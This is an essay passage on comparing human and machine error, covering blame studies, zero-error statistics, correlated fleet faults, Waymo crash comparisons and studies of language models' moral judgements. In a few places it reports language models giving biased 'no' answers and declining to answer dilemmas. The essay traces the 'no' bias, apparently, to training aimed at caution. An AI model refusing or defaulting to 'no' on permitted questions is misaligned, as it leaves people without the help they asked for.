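
In three studies with 628 participants, *Who's to Blame* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that people blamed agents who broke a norm more than agents who followed it, with no difference between humans and machines.

Studies of car crashes disagree too. Bonnefon and colleagues report that, across many experiments, people blame a self-driving car more than a human driver for a comparable crash. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites one study with that result and another in which participants held the car less responsible. When a driver and a semi-autonomous car both fail to avoid a pedestrian, people usually blame the driver more. In *Editorial to the Special Issue on Morality and AI*, Bonnefon describes related work in which the existence of a manual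 mode reduced the blame on the machine, even when nobody could have taken over in time. A panel reviewing the crash in Tempe might therefore assign the errors differently from one reviewing an identical crash in a car without a steering wheel.

These are reactions to short stories, and most participants had probably never dealt with such a machine. The reactions still show that knowing who acted can change a judgment, sometimes against the machine and sometimes in its favour. Subtracting a fixed share of the machine's errors afterwards can't correct for this, because the size and direction of the effect depend on the case.

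### Hiding the agent from the judges

The practical solution is to hide from the judges which agent acted. Someone outside the panel could rewrite the nurse's notes and the robot's log in the same style and remove details that identify the agent, such as batteries or tea breaks. The descriptions should keep what each agent could see and how much time it had, because the judges need this to distinguish an error from bad luck. Each judge should also assess some acts by both agents, so that a strict judge does not raise the error rate of only one.

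Judges may guess which answers came from a machine even when they aren't told. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, a representative sample of 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing that people had written some and the language model GPT-4 the others. They rated GPT-4's as better in almost every respect, including virtue and trustworthiness. When they were then asked to identify the source of each evaluation, they did significantly better than chance. The quality of GPT-4's answers may have revealed their source, which is the weakness that Allen and his colleagues saw in asking judges to identify the machine. Some participants may also have recognised its style while they were still rating. A panel's organisers should therefore ask the judges to guess at the end, and treat the ratings with caution if most of the guesses are right.

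### What a clean record proves

Even judges who identify every error correctly need enough cases to estimate an error rate. Suppose the robot has made 300 independent checks of equal difficulty without an error. Its true error rate could be zero, but it could also be 1 per cent, because a robot with that rate would get through 300 checks without an error about 5 per cent of the time.

The general rule follows from the same calculation. If the error rate is *p*, the probability of no error in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual upper limit, at 95 per cent confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5 per cent:

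(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 trials without an error the limit is 1 per cent, and after 3,000 it is 0.1 per cent.

Kalra and Paddock used this reasoning to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove, or 0.0000000109 per mile. For 95 per cent confidence, self-driving cars would need to cover 3/0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to travel that far.

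Google's cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without killing anyone. By the same rule, that distance was too short to exclude a death rate more than 200 times that of human drivers.

Even 275 million miles would only show that the cars were probably no worse than people. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars really were 20 per cent safer, they would need to travel about 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing it, which would take the same hundred cars 518 years. If they were only 5 per cent safer, they would need 215 billion miles. Comparing rates of less serious events takes much less driving, because those events are more common. The cars would need only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury to show that their rate of reported injuries was no worse than people's.

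The human benchmark will also have changed by the time the test ends. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and Kalra and Paddock attribute much of the fall to better vehicles. The death rate therefore depends on vehicle safety as well as on how well people drive, so a comparison of driving should not credit a self-driving system with lives saved by modern airbags that older cars lack.

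The rule assumes that future trials will be like past ones. A million miles driven in Arizona sunshine are weak evidence of how safely a car drives in snow. When a developer releases new software, the clean record strictly applies only to the old version, although it is probably still good evidence if the changes are small. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers also need simulations, tests of particular scenarios and small pilot schemes, and that some uncertainty will remain when the cars go on sale.

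### Errors that happen together

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that errors are independent, which is often false for machines that run the same program. If a thousand nurses in a thousand homes each have an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious error on a given night, they make 10 errors a night on average, with a standard deviation of about 3, so most nights have between 7 and 13.

If a thousand identical robots replaced the nurses, a shared fault, such as one in the handling of dates, could make all of them fail on the same night. If the chance of this is 0.5 per cent each night, the robots average 5 errors a night, half as many as the nurses. But they make no errors on about 199 nights out of 200 and a thousand on the other, so the standard deviation is about 70.

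A single formula covers both cases and everything in between. Let *n* be the number of agents, *p* the probability that each one errs, and *r* the correlation between any two agents' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always err together. The variance of the total number of errors is the sum of the agents' separate variances, *np*(1 − *p*), plus a contribution of *rp*(1 − *p*) from each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of agents. Together these come to

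variance = *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

For the nurses, *r* is 0 and the variance is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 9.9, whose square root, the standard deviation, is about 3.1. For the robots, *r* is 1 and the variance is 1,000 × 0.005 × 0.995 × 1,000 = 4,975, which gives a standard deviation of about 70.5. For real robots, *r* would usually be between 0 and 1, because each one meets different situations. A fault in recognising people on carpets, for example, does no harm in a home with bare floors. Even a small correlation has a large effect on a large group. If *r* were 0.01, the robots' standard deviation would be 7.4 instead of 2.2. Nurses' errors can also be correlated, if they took the same bad course or if the same flu outbreak leaves every home short of staff.

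Whether this matters depends on what happens after an error. Suppose the region's ambulances can respond to 50 overlooked falls in a morning. They can handle the nurses' errors on almost any day. But on the robots' one bad night in 200, they would leave 950 people waiting, an average of nearly 5 a night over the long run. So the robots make half as many errors as the nurses but leave far more people without help.

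Correlation can also make a test look much bigger than it is. If the thousand robots work for 200 nights without an error, the fault has had only 200 chances to appear, so the 3/*n* rule puts the upper limit on the error rate at 1.5 per cent. Counting all 200,000 shifts as separate chances would wrongly lower that limit to 0.0015 per cent. A fault with a true rate of 0.5 per cent would have a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in 200 nights.

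On the other hand, a single repair corrects every copy. If engineers find and remove the fault after the first bad night, the robots will have made a thousand errors and will not repeat them. The nurses will have made as many after a hundred nights and will go on making ten a night, because each has to learn separately. A comparison over several years could therefore favour the robots even if one over a single bad week did not. That advantage depends on finding the fault and delivering the repair in time, which the Army failed to do for the Patriot at Dhahran. The repair may also introduce a new fault into every copy, so it is safer to install it in a few homes first.

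People seem to expect machines to fail alike. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports that people judge all AIs by what one of them has done. This is reasonable for copies of the same program, but much less so for robots from different manufacturers.

### Average, best or stricter

Once the rates are comparable, someone has to decide how low the machine's rate should be. Bonnefon and colleagues review several policy reports on self-driving cars, which suggest that the cars should at least be provably safer than the average human driver. The main argument for this standard is that more people would die while we waited for perfect cars. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads. If self-driving cars that were 20 per cent safer had done all the driving, about 6,500 fewer people would have died.

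But the average includes drunk drivers. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, alcohol is a factor in 41 per cent of fatal crashes. It doesn't necessarily cause all of them, but if drunk drivers cover few of the miles, the death rate for sober drivers could be as low as 0.65 per 100 million miles. A sober, careful driver who switched to a self-driving car that was only slightly safer than average might therefore be in more danger. Most people think they are this kind of driver. In a representative sample of American drivers, the typical respondent claimed to be in the top quarter and thought that two-thirds of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they did.

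People want machines to make far fewer errors than human experts. Bonnefon and colleagues report that a representative sample of Germans thought experts would be wrong 20 to 30 per cent of the time when predicting whether someone would default on a loan or reoffend. They wanted machines to be wrong less than 10 per cent of the time. Experts are probably wrong more often than the respondents thought, in which case the respondents wanted a larger improvement over experts than they realised.

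Allen and his colleagues thought the goal might be an exemplary moral agent. Using the best people as the benchmark has some merit, because a manufacturer can copy its best program into every robot, while a nursing home cannot copy its best nurse. But the best nurse is hard to identify. If a hundred equally good nurses each made three errors a year on average, about five of them would make none in a given year by luck. A robot that had to match those five would be held to a record that the nurses themselves could not expect to repeat.

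Holding a machine to a stricter standard than any person makes most sense where the machine adds risks that people do not. A thousand robots with the same fault can overwhelm a region's ambulances, and a robot cannot answer for its errors as a nurse can. Pedestrians also bear the risk of self-driving cars without choosing it, though this is also true of other people's driving. But it takes longer to verify that a machine meets a stricter standard. Showing that a self-driving car's death rate was at most a tenth of the human rate would require about 2.75 billion miles without a death, and people would keep dying in ordinary crashes during the test.

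The most sensible benchmark for a particular job seems to be whoever would otherwise do it. If the robot would replace an experienced nurse who knows every resident, being better than the average nurse is not good enough. If the home has no one on duty between midnight and six, even a robot that misses one fall in five would be an improvement, because residents who fall during those hours would otherwise lie there until morning.

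## Studies that compare people and machines at the same task

Driving is one of the few jobs with records of both how often people and machines go wrong and how much of the work each has done. Waymo, an American company that runs driverless taxis, publishes the miles they cover with nobody at the wheel and has to report their crashes to the federal government. According to Waymo's safety page, the taxis had driven 271.3 million such miles by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Over that distance they had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than Waymo estimates human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or a death.

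The latest peer-reviewed version of this comparison is older and also comes from Waymo's own research. In 2025 Kusano and colleagues published it in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, using 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, injury crashes fell by 92 per cent for pedestrians and by 82 per cent for both cyclists and motorcyclists. The newer data cover nearly five times the distance and give similar figures of 93, 86 and 82 per cent. These are the main types of injury crash in the newer data:

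| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's taxis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

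Bonnefon and colleagues note that it matters who a machine's mistakes affect, as well as how many it makes. They give the example of cars that might detect and protect pedestrians less reliably than other road users. Waymo's totals show no sign of this, but they do not separate children from adults, or people with dark skin from people with light skin, so they could still hide a weakness in detecting one group.

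### How Waymo built the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers calculated the human crash rate from police records and official estimates of the miles people drive in the same areas. They included only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. They also gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's taxis drive most, because crash rates vary widely from place to place. In Waymo's table, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

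To compare a self-driving taxi fleet with human drivers, a study needs to count the vehicles in crashes, not the crashes themselves. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. A taxi company's records give the second kind of rate, because they cover only its own cars. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives an American average of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. The average crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, so comparing a taxi fleet's rate with the 2.1 figure would make the fleet look nearly twice as bad as it was.

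The researchers also allowed for crashes that people never report to the police, which the American road safety agency NHTSA estimates at 32 per cent of all injury crashes. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82 to about 74 per cent. The estimate is national, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities.

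Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but the comparison does not adjust for time of day. Nobody has suitable figures for how far people drive at each hour. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo compares its software in simulations with an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the hazard, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. We therefore cannot tell from these data whether the taxis are safer than a sober, attentive person, or by how much.

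When Waymo announced the new figures in September 2026, it said that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. This assumes that people would otherwise have driven every mile that its taxis drove. The taxis often travel empty between passengers, which a private car rarely does. If 40 per cent of the miles were empty, each mile with a passenger would require 1.67 miles of driving, and the reduction in injury crashes per passenger-carrying mile would be about 70 per cent instead of 82 per cent. The original figure is fairer if the taxis replace human taxi drivers, who also drive empty between fares.

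### An independent study

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares highly automated cars with human drivers, using crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. It is a preprint, submitted to a journal, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. The federal reports include scrapes that no human driver would mention to the police, so the three researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and company branding. At least two of them had to agree, and all three discussed the incident when no two did. They judged 22 per cent of 736 crashes involving highly automated cars from various companies to be definitely or possibly reportable.

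Only Waymo published enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* counts 64 crashes of the type studied in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo drove few miles, its rate was 4 per cent higher.

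Waymo's own page reports a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The studies count different kinds of crash over different years, which could explain some of the gap between Waymo's result and that of IIHS. Another likely reason is that IIHS used human crash rates for the whole urban area, while Waymo adjusted them towards the dense districts where its taxis work and people crash more often. That adjustment seems right in principle, but the estimated benefit in the city evidently depends a good deal on it.

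The study's authorship and judgments are independent, but Waymo supplied the mileage and the companies wrote the crash descriptions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint, shows how company-written descriptions could affect such judgments. Jang had a language model classify the same kind of descriptions. In 26 crashes, the coded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model reached that conclusion from the company's description in only 7. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but nobody has measured this.

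Jang's model also applied a version of the reasonable-person test and judged 26.8 per cent of crashes reportable, against 21.6 per cent for the IIHS researchers. If the researchers' share for Waymo's driverless cars were too low by the same proportion, the 68 per cent reduction would become about 61 per cent. That would still clearly support the conclusion that these taxis crash less often than the average driver.

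### Intervals and fatal crashes

The number of crashes also limits how precise these figures can be. If we treat the human rate as known, chance alone gives the following 95 per cent intervals:

- For IIHS's 64 crashes, the reduction is between about 60 and 76 per cent.
- For Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes, where the human rate predicts 1,024, it is between 79 and 85 per cent.
- For serious injuries and deaths, Waymo's table implies 3 crashes where the human rate predicts 58, which gives an interval of 85 to 99 per cent.

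None of these intervals allows for errors in the benchmark. The estimate for serious crashes needs particular care, because Waymo counts one only after obtaining a police report confirming the injury, and marks the case "unknown" until then. Two more confirmed cases would lower the estimate from 95 to 91 per cent.

Fatal crashes cannot yet be compared. Waymo says its cars have not driven far enough for a meaningful result, and it groups deaths with serious injuries. At the American average of 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had three or four deaths over the same distance. Waymo's taxis have now driven almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock set as a minimum, but that figure assumed no deaths and a national rate that includes freeways and country roads. The minimum would be higher if city streets have fewer deaths per mile, which seems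 likely because speeds are lower.

Teoh and his co-authors found no fatal crash in their data, but average human drivers would also have had about an even chance of covering 50 million miles without one. In Waymo's simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. That is encouraging, but a company's simulation of its own software is much weaker evidence than miles on the road.

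The result also does not apply to driverless cars in general. According to Quartz (2026), analysts caution that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), an earlier study of San Francisco, found that Cruise's driverless cars had a higher crash rate than Waymo's. Most companies publish little or no mileage data, and those with good records have more reason to publish.

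### From crashes to errors

A crash rate is only an indirect measure of moral error. Waymo's totals include every crash regardless of fault, so a taxi that is hit from behind while waiting at a red light adds to the total. The totals also exclude errors that don't cause a crash, such as driving past a stopped school bus while children are crossing, which is wrong even if the car hits no one.

Rear-end crashes are slightly better evidence of fault, since the driver behind has usually followed too closely or failed to look. Teoh and his co-authors found that Waymo's cars hit other vehicles from behind 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and were themselves hit from behind 40 per cent less often. The second figure is surprising if the driver behind is usually at fault. Waymo's cars may brake more smoothly than people do, or they may spend less time in traffic where such crashes happen,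 which would make the whole comparison somewhat unfair to people.

To allow for differences in exposure to traffic, one can divide the number of times a group of cars rear-ends another vehicle by the number of times it is rear-ended. For human drivers as a whole the ratio is 1, because every rear-end crash between two of them involves one striking car and one struck car. For Waymo, the ratio from the IIHS figures is 0.09/0.60, or 0.15. Jang calculated the ratio directly for driverless cars from all companies, counting only the more severe crashes, and found 0.12, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.23. The method assumes that a car's chance of being hit depends only on its exposure to traffic. If a car often braked for no reason, other drivers would hit it more, which would lower its ratio and make it look safer than it was. Jang looked for signs of this in how the cars were moving at impact and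 found none.

Insurance claims also depend partly on fault, because people claim against the driver they hold responsible. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covering 25.3 million miles. Injury claims were 92 per cent lower for Waymo's cars than for drivers in general, and 90 per cent lower than for drivers of recent cars with modern safety equipment. The second comparison suggests that newer brakes and airbags explain little of the difference. However, a claim is an allegation, and some people may be quicker to make one against a large company than against an individual.

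Injury counts can also understate how often the machine errs, because an empty taxi has no passenger to hurt. In Jang's data, 52 per cent of the driverless cars that crashed were empty. Among the more severe crashes, someone was injured in 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars and 66 per cent of those involving human drivers. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44 per cent, so by this measure empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in severity. Waymo responds that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with an inflated airbag have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer for the overall crash rate, but the same bad turn can still count as an injury crash when the car has a passenger and not when it is empty.

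Even a perfect count of driving errors would not separate value errors from factual ones. The taxis avoid the crashes that human drivers cause by drinking, looking at a phone or speeding in anger, and single-vehicle crashes, which often involve one of these, have almost disappeared. Much of the improvement probably comes from removing errors of temperament and circumstance, but the crash types alone cannot prove this, since a car with cameras on every side should also do better at an intersection. The taxis can also request help from remote staff in unusual situations, so some of the improvement is due to people.

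### The same dilemmas for people and language models

In studies of moral judgement, researchers can give people and machines the same case, but there is usually no outcome, such as a collision, to show who was wrong. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave four early models driving dilemmas that people had already answered. Like people, the models generally preferred to save humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but they tended to hold these preferences more rigidly. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change the models' answers, and concluded that the earlier findings could not be upheld.

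The most careful comparison so far is Cheung, Maier and Lieder's *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). The abstract of its preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, describes two studies. In one, several models and a representative sample of 285 Americans answered 22 dilemmas, some of which set self-interest against the common good and others the best overall result against a moral rule. The other study was preregistered and had 490 participants.

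The models showed a stronger *omission bias* than the people did. Omission bias is the tendency to judge causing harm as worse than allowing equal or greater harm by doing nothing. A standard example is a parent who refuses a vaccine that kills 5 children in 10,000, although the disease it prevents would kill 10. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually recommended inaction.

All the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no" whatever the question was, a bias the human participants did not have. Suppose the uninjured woman in the nursing home asks the robot to keep her fall a secret, and a nurse consults a language model. A model with this bias leans towards "no" whether the nurse asks "Should I tell her daughter?" or "Should I keep it from her daughter?", even though the two answers give opposite advice. If it answered "no" 70 per cent of the time to each question, it would contradict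 itself in at least 40 per cent of such pairs.

Whether omission bias is an error depends on the moral standard. Someone who judges acts only by their results would call it one, but many philosophers think killing is morally different from letting die, and someone who agrees may regard the models as more scrupulous than the participants. Answering "no" to both of the nurse's questions, however, is a mistake by any standard, because she cannot follow both pieces of advice.

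PsyPost reports that the models showed both biases again in more naturalistic cases, while people showed neither. The artificial style of philosophers' examples therefore does not fully explain the models' biases. The researchers also compared models with and without the fine-tuning that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training probably caused both biases. If they are right, developers trying to make a model cautious and agreeable may have taught it something they did not intend, as happened on a larger scale with emergent misalignment.

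The models did better than people in one respect, giving more altruistic answers when self-interest conflicted with the common good. This fits the hope that a machine without an ego would avoid some human faults. But the models had nothing to lose when they recommended, for example, giving up a bonus for the sake of the team. Their answers, like the ethics professors' stricter principles, may not carry over into conduct.

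The language models in the 2025 study are already old. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* tested leading models on clinical cases in 2026 and found that paraphrasing changed few decisions. This shows some robustness to wording, but the study did not repeat the yes–no test, so the fault found in that test may remain. In January 2026, *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Anthropic's Sonnet the same dilemmas, options and rating scales that earlier human participants had used. As its subtitle suggests, the differences between the models' and the participants' responses depended on context and went beyond a general preference for the best overall result.

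The study's method shows a difficulty in all such comparisons. Sometimes a model declined to answer on the grounds that, as an AI, it had no moral preferences, and the researchers then told it to choose one of the options. This made the data complete but replaced the model's first response with one given under instruction. A model that declines a hard case and refers it to a person may be acting well or avoiding work, and a forced choice does not show which.

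*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) raises a related doubt about good results. Language models tend to reproduce the most frequent word patterns in their training text. Philosophers have written about the trolley problem for decades, so a model's sensible answer to it may tell us little about how the model would handle a new case with the same structure.

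### High ratings for machine-written advice

Readers often think highly of what these models write. In the modified Moral Turing Test that Aharoni and colleagues published in 2024, they preferred GPT-4's moral evaluations to human ones. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's advice with that of a stronger human competitor, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". American readers rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

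This study and Cheung, Maier and Lieder's test different things, so their results can both hold even though they seem to conflict and GPT-4o appears in both. The column's readers see one answer per letter, so they cannot know what the model would have said if the question had been put the other way round. A kindly explained "no" may deserve a high rating on its own, and so may the opposite reply, so the inconsistency appears only when somebody compares the two.

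Ratings also depend on style and on whether the reader already agrees. If most readers share a prejudice, advice that agrees with it will score well. A guess about missing facts, like those models made in *ClinDet-Bench*, will often sound more helpful than a request for more information. In an interview with PsyPost, Maier warned people not to rely uncritically on language models, because their answers can seem compelling on the surface. High ratings do show that a model can write moral advice that people find useful, which has some value when the alternative is an equally fallible friend.

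A recent study can also mislead if it tests old models. *A moral Turing test* appeared in August 2026, but its machine answers came from two versions of GPT-3.5, which were several generations out of date. In the study, 153 participants read moral judgments by these models and by 30 people, and said which they thought came from a machine. Like people, the models more readily accepted sacrificing one person to save several when the act was impersonal, such as diverting a trolley, than when someone had to push the victim. The study therefore helps to show where a human bias can reappear in a machine, but it provides little evidence about the quality of current models.

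### What the comparisons leave out

Both the driving studies and the dilemma studies suggest that machines are less prone to errors that come from selfishness or a bad temper. Almost all their other findings are hard to combine because they concern different machines. A taxi's crash record and a chatbot's habit of answering "no", for example, each describe one kind of machine and give no indication of how the other would perform.

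Written dilemmas also leave out nearly opposite causes of error for machines and people. They state the facts, so a machine cannot fail because of a dirty lens, and neither side has to notice that something is missing. The human participants are usually sitting down, in no hurry, with nobody shouting at them. The seminary students who walked past a groaning man would probably have done very well on a questionnaire. These studies therefore compare people and machines without most of the circumstances in which people do wrong and without two of the main causes of machine error.

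A crash rate combines crashes caused by tired drivers, poorly taught drivers and software that lost track of a pedestrian, so it does not show how much each cause contributes. It also reveals little about a fault that every driverless taxi shares if the conditions that trigger it have not yet occurred. Waymo pools results from successive versions of its software because dividing the miles between them would leave too few crashes to analyse. A version worse than its predecessors could therefore go unnoticed for some time.

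A study of conduct in a nursing home could fill part of the gap. Nurses and a language model would receive the same calls, incomplete notes and interruptions over the same shifts, while other staff checked on every resident so nobody came to harm. The researchers would count how many residents the nurses and the model each overlooked or woke unnecessarily, and how often each asked for missing facts before deciding.
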